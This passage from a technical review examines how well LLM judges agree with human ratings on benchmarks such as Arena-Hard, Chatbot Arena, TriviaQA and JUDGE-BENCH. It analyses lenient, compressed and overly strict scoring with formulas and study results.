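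The choice of questions mattered more than the choice of judge. Li and colleagues applied the same filter to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4-Turbo judge answers to 250 selected prompts and 250 random ones. Agreement with confidence intervals was 88.6% on the selected prompts and 36.4% on the random ones, and the Spearman correlation fell from 91.5% to 45.5%. A good judge may show low agreement with human rankings if the questions are so easy that most models answer them equally well.

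The paper's best-known result, 98.6% agreement with human preferences, involves a further adjustment. Users and judges both tend to favour long answers with a lot of formatting, and Li and colleagues removed this effect from both sides by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j+\beta \cdot x_{ij})}}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the difference between the two answers in length and in their use of headings, bold text and lists, and $\beta$ is the effect of those differences on the verdict, so the ratings $\theta$ exclude that effect. With the human votes adjusted in this way and limited to hard English prompts, Arena-Hard's agreement with them was 94.4% before the judge's verdicts were also adjusted for style and 98.6% after.

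AlpacaEval is a similar benchmark with 805 instructions from older datasets. Its length-controlled version fits a regression to the judge's verdicts to estimate which answer would have won if both had been equally long. This version costs about $10 per model and had a Spearman correlation of 91.9% with the April 2024 human ranking, compared with 89.9% for MT-bench. When the same benchmarks were compared with the style-adjusted human ranking, AlpacaEval's correlation fell to 88.1% and MT-bench's rose to 90.7%.

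### How much depends on the baseline model

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much accuracy is lost when benchmarks such as Arena-Hard rely on a single baseline (an "anchor"). They used Arena-Hard v2.0, which has 500 difficult queries and 250 creative writing tasks. Five open-weight judges compared all pairs among 22 models, making about 866,000 comparisons. The researchers could then rank the models using each of the 22 as the baseline and compare each ranking with Chatbot Arena's. The table gives Kendall's tau.

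| Judge | All pairs compared | Best baseline | Worst baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 0.581 | 0.371 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.562 | 0.371 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 0.505 | 0.276 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 0.505 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.410 | 0.229 |

When all pairs are compared, the best and worst judges differ by 0.18. For a single judge, the best and worst baselines differ by 0.18 to 0.31. A poor choice of baseline could therefore cancel the gain from choosing a better judge.

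The worst baselines were the strongest and weakest models. When DeepSeek-V3 judged, OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 questions, and those questions gave no information about the order of the models it had beaten. A question helps to separate two models only if they get different verdicts against the baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call the share of such cases the informativeness $I$ of the baseline. It was 45% for o3 and 61% for o3 Mini, the best on this measure. If an evaluator needs $N$ informative questions, the benchmark must have

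$$N_{\text{total}} = \frac{N}{I}$$

questions in all. Suppose one model is better than another on 55% of the questions that separate them. A standard one-sided test needs 617 informative questions to have an 80% chance of detecting this, so the benchmark would need about 1,370 questions with o3 as the baseline and about 1,010 with o3 Mini. Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a baseline from the middle of the ranking and, for three models or fewer, comparing all pairs directly.

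A better baseline would not restore the 2024 level of agreement. In the original Arena-Hard results, GPT-4-Turbo's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.80, so it put about 10% of model pairs in the wrong order. With GPT-OSS 120B as the judge and all pairs compared, about 24% were in the wrong order. Adding questions hardly helped either, as DeepSeek-V3's ranking from all pairs was on average about as close to the human one with 50 questions as with 750. The two studies differ in their questions, judges and models, and the newer models may be closer in quality. None of the newer study's five judges was a leading closed model, so a stronger judge might have done better.

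### Newer judges against human votes

*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay et al., 2025) compared GPT-4.1's choices with users' votes on Search Arena, a version of Chatbot Arena in which the competing models search the web and cite sources. Users picked a winner in about 3,475 of some 5,100 single-turn contests. GPT-4.1 chose the same answer in 2,298 of these, or 66%, and the other answer in 1,102. Without GPT-4.1's few ties, agreement was 68%, far below GPT-4's 87% in 2023.

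Part of this drop comes from the procedure. GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders, and its inconsistent verdicts were counted as ties and excluded. GPT-4.1 judged each pair once, in random order, so its uncertain verdicts stayed in. The task was also different, and the competing models were probably closer in quality than GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B were.

GPT-4.1 also declared too few ties. It did so in 4% of contests, while users called both answers equally good or equally bad in 32%. A second method from Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues counted the relevant facts in each answer and declared a tie when the counts were close. This method matched fewer of the users' winners (1,862) but also contradicted the user less often (817 cases). Giving clear verdicts was GPT-4's main advantage over its rivals in 2023, but it leads to more wrong verdicts when the answers are evenly matched.

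The most recent comparison, by Han and Kim, gives evaluators little reason to pick the largest model available. The small, cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed best with Chatbot Arena voters, with a kappa of 0.30 and a Kendall's tau of 0.89. Claude Haiku 4.5 was close behind. Claude Opus 5.5, the most capable of the five judges, had a kappa of 0.20 and a tau of 0.67.

More verdicts would not have corrected the weaker judges. For 23 pairs of models where voters preferred one model at least 60% of the time, Han and Kim asked how many verdicts each judge needed to name that model reliably. Flash-Lite and Haiku needed only 25 on 22 of the 23 pairs. Naming it reliably from human votes took 50 or more votes on eight pairs, because single votes are noisier than a good judge's verdicts. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus 5.5 failed to name the voters' choice reliably on eight pairs, Claude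 Sonnet 5.5 on six, and GPT-6 Luna on 16.

These results do not show that frontier models are worse judges in general. The study used a single prompt and included no top model from OpenAI or Google. It ran Opus and Sonnet with low reasoning effort and GPT-6 Luna with none. But an evaluator who assumed that the most capable Claude model would be the best judge of chat would have been wrong.

Soumik's *Judging the Judges*, a study of ways to reduce bias on MT-bench and two other sets, supports the same conclusion. The highest agreement of any setup, 71.0%, came from the mid-priced Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% with the same method, at about 15 times the price. The 1.5-point difference doesn't prove that Flash is better, but it gives little reason to pay more for Sonnet.

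In September 2026, Arena published a test of twelve judges on 1,460 English votes from that year. Han and Kim report that the judges agreed with each other far more often than with the voters. Even when all twelve preferred the same answer, the voter had chosen it only 60.6% of the time. The same pattern appeared in 2023, when GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 agreed with each other on 94% to 96% of votes without ties, and with users on 83% to 87%.

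Agreement can also be low when the human standard involves something unusual. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human preferences between chatbot answers that contain advertising and tested eight current judges on them, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The best judge matched people only about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing among the three possible verdicts. A majority vote of all eight did worse than Qwen3-8B, a small open model, once it had been trained on human preferences of this kind. With enough human labels, training a small judge may therefore work better than looking for a larger one.

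On the original MT-bench votes, newer models have not clearly improved on GPT-4. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, the same as GPT-4 in 2023, though the two studies handled ties somewhat differently. There may be little room for improvement, since the human raters disagree with each other in about one case out of five.

### Chatbot Arena votes as a standard

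When a judge disagrees with a voter, either may be wrong, or the question may have no right answer. Suppose 60% of users would prefer the first of two answers and 40% the second. The best a judge can do is always pick the more popular answer, and it will still agree with only 60% of single votes. This could explain much of the disagreement in Arena's result, where the judge matched 60.6% of votes, since models near the top of the ranking often give answers of similar quality. Han and Kim found some support for this. Their three cheaper judges often all disagreed with the same single vote, but when votes were added up by pairs of models, the three shared only one wrong conclusion in 23.

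To test the votes, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, asked graduate students to judge 160 random contests between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models without knowing which model had written each answer. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each contest. They agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters who had missed factual errors. GPT-4 as a judge agreed with the voters in 76% of cases and with the students in 76% to 81%. If that small difference is real, GPT-4 agreed more with careful readers than with the original voters.

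The voters are not a random sample of people who use AI. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models, and warned that questions typed into a free chat site may not resemble those in professional use. The site has since grown from 240,000 votes in January 2024 to more than 82 million in June 2026, by Arena's count. Its voters are probably a broader group now, but they are still people who choose to visit the site.

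Users' votes also depend on presentation. When LMArena adjusted its ranking for length and formatting in 2024, the order of the models changed. In July 2026 Arena added a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference. Each adjustment gives evaluators another human standard to compare a judge against, and a judge that matches one standard well may match another badly, as happened with AlpacaEval.

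In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first on Chatbot Arena. They searched for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, so ordinary noise would rarely have this effect. Still, the leading models were almost tied, so an evaluator should not reject a judge for swapping two of them. Rankings from MT-bench's expert votes were more robust. Overall, rankings from LLM judges were about as fragile as those from human votes.

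The most serious criticism comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which argued that large AI companies could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of many scores is likely to be too high. The paper estimated that this could add 100 points or more, and also argued that access to Chatbot Arena data helps companies tune their models to the site.

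Arena replied that the 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of noise. It estimated that a company testing 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage shrinks as new votes come in. On the usual rating scale, 11 points raise a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to about 52%, while 100 points would raise it to 64%. Arena also pointed out that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. Still, it promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

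An advantage of 11 points would matter only between close rivals, so if Arena's figures are right, the ranking can still be used to tell good judges from bad ones. However, these are the company's own figures, and Arena, which reported annualized revenue of $100 million in June 2026, has a strong commercial interest in the reputation of its votes.

Critics of Chatbot Arena reported that training on its data could improve a model's performance by 112%. Arena replied that this experiment used Arena-Hard, which relies on an LLM judge instead of human votes. If so, the experiment does not show that companies can tune their models to please voters, but it does suggest that they can raise their scores on a benchmark with a fixed LLM judge by training on similar data.

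Even honest votes measure what users prefer, which may not be what an evaluator wants to measure. The two are close for a casual chatbot, but a judge of a legal or medical assistant should disagree with users when it catches an error most of them would miss. Han and Kim suggest this could be why the larger Claude models agreed less with voters than the small ones did, since larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation. Their data could not test this idea, because that would require experts to check the facts in the answers on which the judges and voters disagreed.

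## Judges that give nearly everything a high score

Several faults can make a judge give nearly everything a high score, and some do much more damage than others.

### Shifted scores, compressed scores and missed errors

Suppose human raters would give an answer the score $H$. A simple model of the judge's score $J$ is

$$J = a + bH + e$$

where $a$ is a constant shift, $b$ is the share of a real difference that survives in the judge's scores, and $e$ is random error.

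A constant shift alone distorts averages and pass rates but, below the top of the scale, leaves the ranking intact.

Score compression means that $b$ is below 1. With $a = 5$ and $b = 0.5$, two answers that people would score 4 and 8 receive 7 and 9. The order is still right on average, but the gap has halved, and random errors may be as large as before. The number of answers needed to detect a difference grows with $(\sigma/b)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the random error. If $\sigma$ stays the same, halving $b$ quadruples the number of answers needed. Whole-number scores make this worse because two answers of different quality can easily get the same score.

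Passing wrong answers is worse, because a judge that misses an error scores the answer as if it were correct, and rescaling can't then separate wrong answers from correct ones. The ranking of models can also change if one model makes more of the errors that the judge misses.

### The pass rate a lenient judge reports

The cost of missed errors is easiest to calculate when the judge only passes or fails each answer. Let $t$ be the share of a model's answers that are good. The judge passes a share $s$ of the good answers (its sensitivity), which contributes $st$ to the pass rate. It rejects a share $c$ of the bad ones (its specificity) and passes the rest, which contributes $(1-c)(1-t)$. The pass rate it reports is

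$$p = st + (1-c)(1-t)$$

A judge with $s = 0.95$ and $c = 0.30$ passes 95% of good answers and 70% of bad ones. It gives a model with 60% good answers a score of $0.57 + 0.28 = 85\%$, and a model with 80% good answers a score of $0.76 + 0.14 = 90\%$. Both models look good, and the 20-point gap between them shrinks to 5 points. The weaker model gains 25 points and the stronger one only 10, because the weaker one has more bad answers for the judge to miss.

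Rearranging the formula shows how much of any gap survives:

$$p = (1-c) + (s+c-1)\,t$$

The factor $s+c-1$ is 0.25 in this example. It is 0 for a judge that passes everything and for one that flips a coin, so neither can tell any two models apart.

With perfect grading, an evaluator would need about 80 answers per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between pass rates of 60% and 80% at the 5% significance level. With this judge, the evaluator would need about 680, roughly nine times as many. A gap a quarter as large would normally require 16 times as many, but pass rates near 100% vary less from sample to sample. An evaluator who has measured $s$ and $c$ can correct the pass rates with the formula, but the correction does not restore the lost precision.

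The formula assumes that the judge is equally lenient towards every model. If it isn't, more answers will not fix the ranking.

### Thirteen judges on TriviaQA

Thakur and colleagues measured leniency on a task that leaves little room for opinion. Nine models, from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, answered 400 questions from TriviaQA, a set of short-answer quiz questions. Thirteen judges, made up of eleven language models and two simple text-matching rules, then marked each answer "correct" or "incorrect" based on the question and its reference answers. In a separate check, individual human raters agreed with their majority vote on 98.5% of answers.

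People passed 70% of the answers on average across the nine models. GPT-4 Turbo passed 69%, Mistral 7B 80% and Llama-3 8B 83%. As the formula predicts, Mistral 7B added more to the weakest model's score than to the strongest's. It added 13 points to the 56% that people gave the weakest model, but only 5 points to the 91.5% they gave the strongest.

Llama-3 8B still agreed with people on more than 80% of the answers. Thakur and colleagues found several cases in which a judge had a high agreement rate but its scores were off by 10 to 20 points. For example, if a judge agrees with people on 85% of answers and all its mistakes come from passing wrong answers, its pass rate is 15 points too high. If half its mistakes come from rejecting good answers instead, the errors cancel and the pass rate is correct.

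To estimate how judges behave when unsure, the researchers assumed that a judge applies the criteria correctly with probability $P_c$ and otherwise passes the answer with probability $P_+$, whether it is right or wrong. This gives

$$s = P_c + (1-P_c)P_+ \qquad c = P_c + (1-P_c)(1-P_+)$$

Adding the two equations shows that $P_c = s + c - 1$, the same factor that determines how much of a gap remains. Ten of the eleven language models had a $P_+$ above 0.5, which means that they tended to pass an answer when in doubt. The exception was JudgeLM, a model trained for grading, with a $P_+$ of 0.19. That estimate is hard to reconcile with its average pass rate, about five points above the human one.

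Thakur and colleagues concluded that small models are more likely than large ones to pass an answer when in doubt. Their estimates suggest that the better judges differed mainly in being in doubt less often. Llama-3 70B had a $P_+$ of 0.90, as high as most of the small models, but its $P_c$ was 0.87, so it passed about 12% of wrong answers. Llama-2 70B, an older model of the same size, had a $P_c$ of 0.66 and a $P_+$ of 0.99, so it passed about a third of wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo passed about 9%.

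Most of the errors that strong judges missed were incomplete answers. On answers from Llama-2 7B, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of those that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were incomplete. Llama-3 70B caught 97% and 23%, respectively. For example, one question asked for five Tudor monarchs, and an answer could give the right names but leave out the numbers after Edward, Mary and Elizabeth. Human raters had instructions to reject such answers, though a teacher might well accept them. Some weaker judges made more obvious mistakes. Llama-2 70B, for instance, often passed answers that were just "Yes" or "Sure".

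A judge that inflates scores can still rank models much as people do. Mistral 7B's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's. The best ranking, with a correlation of 0.99, came from a rule that passed any answer containing a reference answer word for word. The rule's scores were about 15 points too low on average, but they were too low for every model.

Llama-3.1 70B was much more accurate than Mistral 7B on single answers, with a Scott's pi of 0.88 against 0.66, but its rank correlation was only 0.94. It passed 65% of the answers from the chat version of Llama-2 13B, while people passed 56.5%, so it ranked that model above two that people had placed higher. An evenly lenient judge therefore harms a ranking less than a more accurate judge that is unevenly lenient. However, the nine models differed widely in quality, which makes a high rank correlation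 fairly easy to reach.

### Fourteen judges on programming feedback

Judges missed far more errors when the task had no short correct answer. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used 366 incorrect Python programs written by high-school students. Language models wrote feedback on each program, and human experts labelled the feedback from six of these models as valid or invalid. Fourteen models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the same feedback. The judges could see the assignment, the student's program, the feedback model's corrected version, and the test results.

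Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this "agreeableness bias". A plain agreement rate doesn't show it, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that passed 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid feedback would agree with the experts on 91% of items, while a judge that passed everything would agree on 92.5%.

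The experts found that 86.5% of GPT-4's feedback was valid, compared with 95.4% of Claude 3 Opus's. According to the pass-rate formula, a judge with these error rates would report 93% for GPT-4 and 95% for Claude 3 Opus. An evaluator would probably conclude that the two models were about equally good, although GPT-4 gave invalid feedback almost three times as often.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most errors, with a specificity of 53.5%, but had the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%. It would agree with the experts on only about 82% of items, so an evaluator who chose a judge by agreement rate would instead pick one that caught half as many errors. Using Gemini would widen the reported gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 to 3.3 points. But the number of items needed to detect the gap would fall by only about a tenth, because pass rates near 80% vary more by chance than pass rates near 95%.

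These results suggest that strong judges can be lenient too, so choosing one as the default does not avoid the problem. Several of the fourteen were leading models when they came out, and a high rank on Chatbot Arena did not guarantee high specificity. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback was accepted by all fourteen, so switching from one to another would not have caught those errors. The study covers only one task, though, and newer models may be better at finding mistakes in code.

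### Scores bunched near the top of the scale

When lenient judges give numerical scores, they often crowd them into a narrow range near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve open-weight judges score a preferred and a rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts. Each judge scored every answer separately, without a reference, ten times on each of two scales. On the ten-point scale, preferred answers usually scored above 8, and rejected answers scored only slightly lower. Qwen2.5 70B, for example, gave the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8.

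The scores also varied between runs. The most consistent judges gave an answer their own most common score for it in only 70% to 80% of runs, and the least consistent in 40% to 50%. When good and bad answers score about a point apart, a one-point change between runs can reverse their order.

The table shows how often the judges put the two answers in the right order, averaged over all twelve.

| Scale | Preferred answer scored higher | Tie | Rejected answer scored higher |
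|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 34% | 53% | 13% |
| 1 to 10 | 43% | 36% | 21% |

The finer scale removed about a third of the ties, but almost half of the additional verdicts were wrong, so the extra points added little information for most of these judges. Llama-3 70B did better, with about 70% of its additional verdicts right.

GPT-4, not people, chose the "preferred" answers in this study. That affects which verdicts counted as right or wrong, but not the ties or the bunching of scores. The study also cannot show that the scores were too high by human standards, since many of the rejected answers may have been quite good.

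In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six LLM judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, score 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. All raters could use fractions, so the scales differed in range but not in how finely a rater could score. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average judge score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

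These differences are small compared with those between judges. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.816 with human scores, and Mistral 7B's had 0.596. The best scale also varied by task. On MT-bench it was 0–10, with a correlation of 0.570 compared with 0.517 for 0–5. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, though, so this reversal may be due to chance. The results slightly favor starting with 0–5, but they give no reason to expect that changing the range will make a poor judge good.

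MT-bench also shows why a small average error can be misleading. The average judge and human scores there differed by no more than 9% of the 0–5 scale, the smallest gap among the six benchmarks, but the intraclass correlation was the lowest. This can happen when people give most answers similar scores.

Changing the scale partway through an evaluation is riskier than using a slightly worse scale throughout. Li, Zhao and colleagues also compared each judge's scores across the different scales, after converting them to the same range. The intraclass correlation averaged 0.95 for toxicity ratings but 0.74 for MT-bench. For Mistral 7B on MT-bench it was only 0.48, so an 8 out of 10 from such a judge does not mean the same as a 4 out of 5.

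A judge that gives the same score every time may still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) used two small local models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, as judges. The judges scored 300 answers from GPT-2, which is very weak by today's standards, from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers and agreed with each other almost perfectly.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
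|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Mean difference from human score | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Average size of error | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |

Llama-3-8B was more consistent than Qwen2.5-7B but also more lenient and less accurate. Subtracting 23 points from all its scores would correct the average but leave its correlation with human scores at 0.275. Qwen2.5-7B's mean absolute error was twice its mean difference from human scores, so it must have scored many answers too low as well as too high. Both judges gave high marks, but their main fault was that their scores hardly distinguished the answers people considered good from the rest. On mathematics, Llama-3-8B's correlation with human scores was 0.03.

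### GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus as judges

The best-known example of a lenient judge comes from Arena-Hard. In April 2024, LMSYS had GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus grade the same benchmark and compared their scores. A score of 50 means a model is as good as the fixed baseline, GPT-4-0314.

| Model | Claude 3 Opus as judge | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0125-preview | 76.3 | 78.0 | −1.7 |
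| Claude 3 Opus | 71.8 | 60.4 | +11.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 63.6 | 46.8 | +16.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 56.1 | 41.5 | +14.6 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 30.6 | 37.9 | −7.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 34.7 | 24.8 | +9.9 |
| Yi-34B | 46.6 | 23.1 | +23.5 |
| Starling-LM-7B-beta | 45.0 | 23.0 | +22.0 |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Yi-34B lost clearly to the baseline. With Opus as the judge, it was almost level.

LMSYS read examples on which Opus and GPT-4-Turbo disagreed. Opus was much less likely to give harsh verdicts, especially to call one answer "significantly better" than the other. It sometimes missed small errors and sometimes identified them but treated them as minor. GPT-4-Turbo penalized an answer heavily when an error led to a wrong result. The difference was clearest in coding and mathematics, where one small mistake can make the whole answer useless.

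In pairwise grading a judge cannot give both answers high marks, so its leniency appears as near-ties. Suppose a model should win 20 of 100 comparisons with the baseline and lose 80. If a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half, its score is 20%. A judge that turns half of the wins and half of the losses into ties reports 10 wins, 50 ties and 40 losses, which makes 35%. In general, if the judge turns a share $\tau$ of clear verdicts into ties, a true win rate $w$ becomes

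$$w_J = (1-\tau)\,w + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Every score moves towards 50%, so models that lose to the baseline score higher and models that beat it score lower. Every gap shrinks by the factor $1-\tau$.

This fits part of the table, where Yi-34B, Starling and GPT-3.5 move up towards 50 and GPT-4-0125-preview moves slightly down. But even under this simple scoring, near-ties would have to replace about 87% of the clear verdicts on Yi-34B and only 6% of those on GPT-4-0125-preview, so Opus cannot have been equally lenient with all of these models. Near-ties also cannot explain why Claude 3 Sonnet rises from below 50 to 63.6, or why GPT-4-0613 falls further below 50. Opus's preference for models from its own family probably explains some of the Claude scores.

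The two judges also differed on some coding questions, where Opus favored a simple answer that would teach the user more and GPT-4-Turbo favored the most practical one. LMSYS considered both preferences valid but thought GPT-4-Turbo's was probably closer to the average user's. In 80% of all comparisons, the judges' verdicts were at most one step apart on the five-point scale.

Leniency was therefore not the main reason Opus's ranking matched the human one poorly. Near-tied scores would have left many more pairs of models unseparated, but Opus separated almost as many pairs as GPT-4-Turbo did and put more of them in the wrong order. For example, GPT-4-0613 was well ahead of GPT-3.5, Yi-34B and Starling when GPT-4-Turbo judged, but behind all three when Opus did.

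Opus was a strong model at the time. The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024) reported that it took first place on Chatbot Arena in March 2024 and lost it to a new version of GPT-4 by April 12. In May, LMSYS's *What’s up with Llama 3?* (2024) still counted it among the six strongest models. An evaluator who chose the top-ranked model on Chatbot Arena in late March 2024 as the default judge would have chosen Opus, despite its lenient scoring.

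### Judges that are stricter than people

Some judges reject more answers than people do. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom et al., 2026) tested models on questions about South Korean fire-safety regulations. GPT-4o graded the answers as correct or incorrect against the National Fire Agency's official replies. To check the judge, two of the researchers graded a set of GPT-4o's own answers using the official replies and the relevant legal texts. They passed 72.0% of the answers, and GPT-4o passed 62.1%.

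GPT-4o wrongly passed 0.9% of all the answers but wrongly rejected 10.8%, which gives it a specificity of 97% and a sensitivity of 85%. It often rejected answers that were consistent with the official reply but left out some detail. The judges on TriviaQA, by contrast, passed incomplete answers that the human raters were told to reject. A judge's leniency therefore depends partly on the task and on how strict the human raters are, so a model that is lenient on one task may not be lenient on another.

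GPT-4 Turbo was also slightly stricter than people on TriviaQA, where it scored seven of the nine models lower than the human raters did. Even in the study of programming feedback, the largest error by any single judge was an underestimate. That judge found 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback valid, while the experts found 92.8% valid.

The table uses the pass-rate formula to compare the effects of different kinds of error. It applies each judge's error rates to the earlier example, in which one model has 60% good answers and the other 80%. The last column gives the number of items needed to detect the difference, as a multiple of the number needed with perfect grading.

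| Judge and task | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reports for 60% | Reports for 80% | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, TriviaQA | 96% | 91% | 61% | 79% | 1.3 times |
| GPT-4o, fire-safety questions | 85% | 97% | 52% | 69% | 1.7 times |
| Llama-2 70B, TriviaQA | 99.7% | 66% | 73% | 86% | 1.8 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, programming feedback | 84% | 54% | 69% | 76% | 7 times |
| Typical judge, programming feedback | 96% | 25% | 88% | 92% | 10 times |

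The table shows that an average score close to the human one is a poor guide to a judge's usefulness. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures are closer to the true 60% and 80% than the typical programming-feedback judge's, and on average about as close as GPT-4o's, but it would need four times as many items as GPT-4o. A strict judge can be a good one, as long as it rejects bad answers much more often than good ones. The table does not show which model is the best judge, because the tasks differ in difficulty.

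### Remedies for leniency

Reference answers sharply reduced GPT-4's failures in the small math test by Zheng and colleagues. But every judge on TriviaQA also had reference answers, and the weaker judges still passed many wrong answers. A reference also does little to settle how complete an answer has to be. Unless the evaluator states that in the criteria, the judge and the human raters may apply different standards to the same reference.

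Girrbach and colleagues note that pairwise prompts can reduce score compression, because two answers that would each receive an 8 on their own may differ clearly when judged together. The comparison between GPT-4-Turbo and Opus shows the limits of this remedy. A lenient judge can still rate a clear win as a narrow one, and an error it misses will not count against either answer. Pairwise verdicts also don't show whether either answer is good enough to use.

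Stricter prompts are the easiest remedy to try. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton describes an AI grader that gave generous scores across the board when the prompt only asked it to assess quality, and found that the wording of the request made a large difference. However, a stricter prompt can lower scores without making it easier to tell models apart. Suppose it raises a judge's specificity from 30% to 50% but lowers its sensitivity from 95% to 75%. The judge now gives the two models in the example pass rates of 65% and 70%, instead of 85% and 90%. The gap is still 5 points, and because pass rates closer to 50% vary more by chance, the evaluator would need about twice as many items as before to detect it.

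More detailed instructions also have mixed results. On TriviaQA, Thakur and colleagues tried four prompts, ranging from a bare request of about 45 tokens to about 300 tokens of guidelines and examples. With longer instructions, GPT-4 Turbo and the two newest 70B Llama models agreed with people slightly more often, while the other judges agreed less, perhaps because they could not follow so many rules. A prompt that makes one judge stricter in the right way may therefore make another worse. The evaluator should test the prompt on answers with human labels, including enough bad answers to measure specificity.

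If the judge's scores are bunched together and the evaluator can read the model's internal probabilities, a weighted average can recover some of the lost detail. Instead of taking the single score that the judge writes, the evaluator computes

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} i \cdot P(i)$$

where $P(i)$ is the probability that the judge assigns to score $i$. Suppose a judge would most likely give two answers an 8. For the first it puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 9, and for the second 60% on 8 and 40% on 7. The weighted scores are 8.4 and 7.6, so the tie disappears. In tests by Girrbach and colleagues on sets of paired answers, this method and a related one, which used the probability that the judge would answer "yes" when asked whether an answer was good, matched or beat ordinary ten-point scores for most judges. The gains reached 5 percentage points in average accuracy. Weighting cannot help with an error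 that the judge has missed entirely, because the wrong answer then gets the same probabilities as a right one.

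## How far agreement on chat carries over to other tasks

Much of the evidence for default judges comes from chat, but evaluators use the same judges to grade summaries, legal analyses, marketing ideas and safety tests. On those tasks, a judge's agreement with people ranges from very high to worse than chance.

### JUDGE-BENCH

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) is one of the broadest early comparisons of LLM and human ratings. Its benchmark, JUDGE-BENCH, contains more than 70,000 items from 20 datasets that people had already rated, including translations, summaries, recipes and dialogue. Eleven models rated the same items, usually with the instructions that the human raters had received. The table shows the six models that almost always gave a usable rating. It gives kappa for datasets where items were sorted into categories and Spearman's correlation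 for those where they were scored.

| Judge | Average kappa | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Command R+ | 0.10 | 0.30 |

GPT-4o did best overall, but the large open models came close. The full results compare the six judges 32 times, because some datasets have several parts or two kinds of rating. GPT-4o came first or tied for first in 18 of those comparisons. Mixtral 8x22B was better than GPT-4o at rating summaries (0.54 against 0.35), and even the smaller Mixtral 8x7B was better at telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones (0.55 against 0.34).

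Agreement with people varied more across tasks than among the better judges. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and people's was 0.82 on step-by-step solutions to math problems and 0.78 on recipes, but only 0.17 on one set of Chinese-to-English translations. On a set of conversations rated for safety, its kappa was −0.24, which is worse than chance. Models sometimes refused to rate sensitive items, and the researchers replaced those refusals with random ratings. Random ratings pull kappa towards 0, so they cannot explain a negative value.

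Disagreement among the human raters explains only part of this variation. Where several people had rated each item, Bavaresco and colleagues estimated how well a single rater agreed with the combined rating. GPT-4o did better than a single rater on recipes (0.78 against 0.65) and almost as well on the factual consistency of summaries (0.72 against 0.74), but much worse on one set of dialogue ratings (0.05 against 0.58).

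Two further results suggest that agreement with chat votes may overstate how well a judge will agree with people on other tasks. On the datasets with scores, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts, perhaps because non-experts pay more attention to surface features. The judges also agreed with people less on model-written text, which LLM judges usually grade, than on human-written text. Both comparisons involve different datasets, so differences in difficulty could explain some of each gap.

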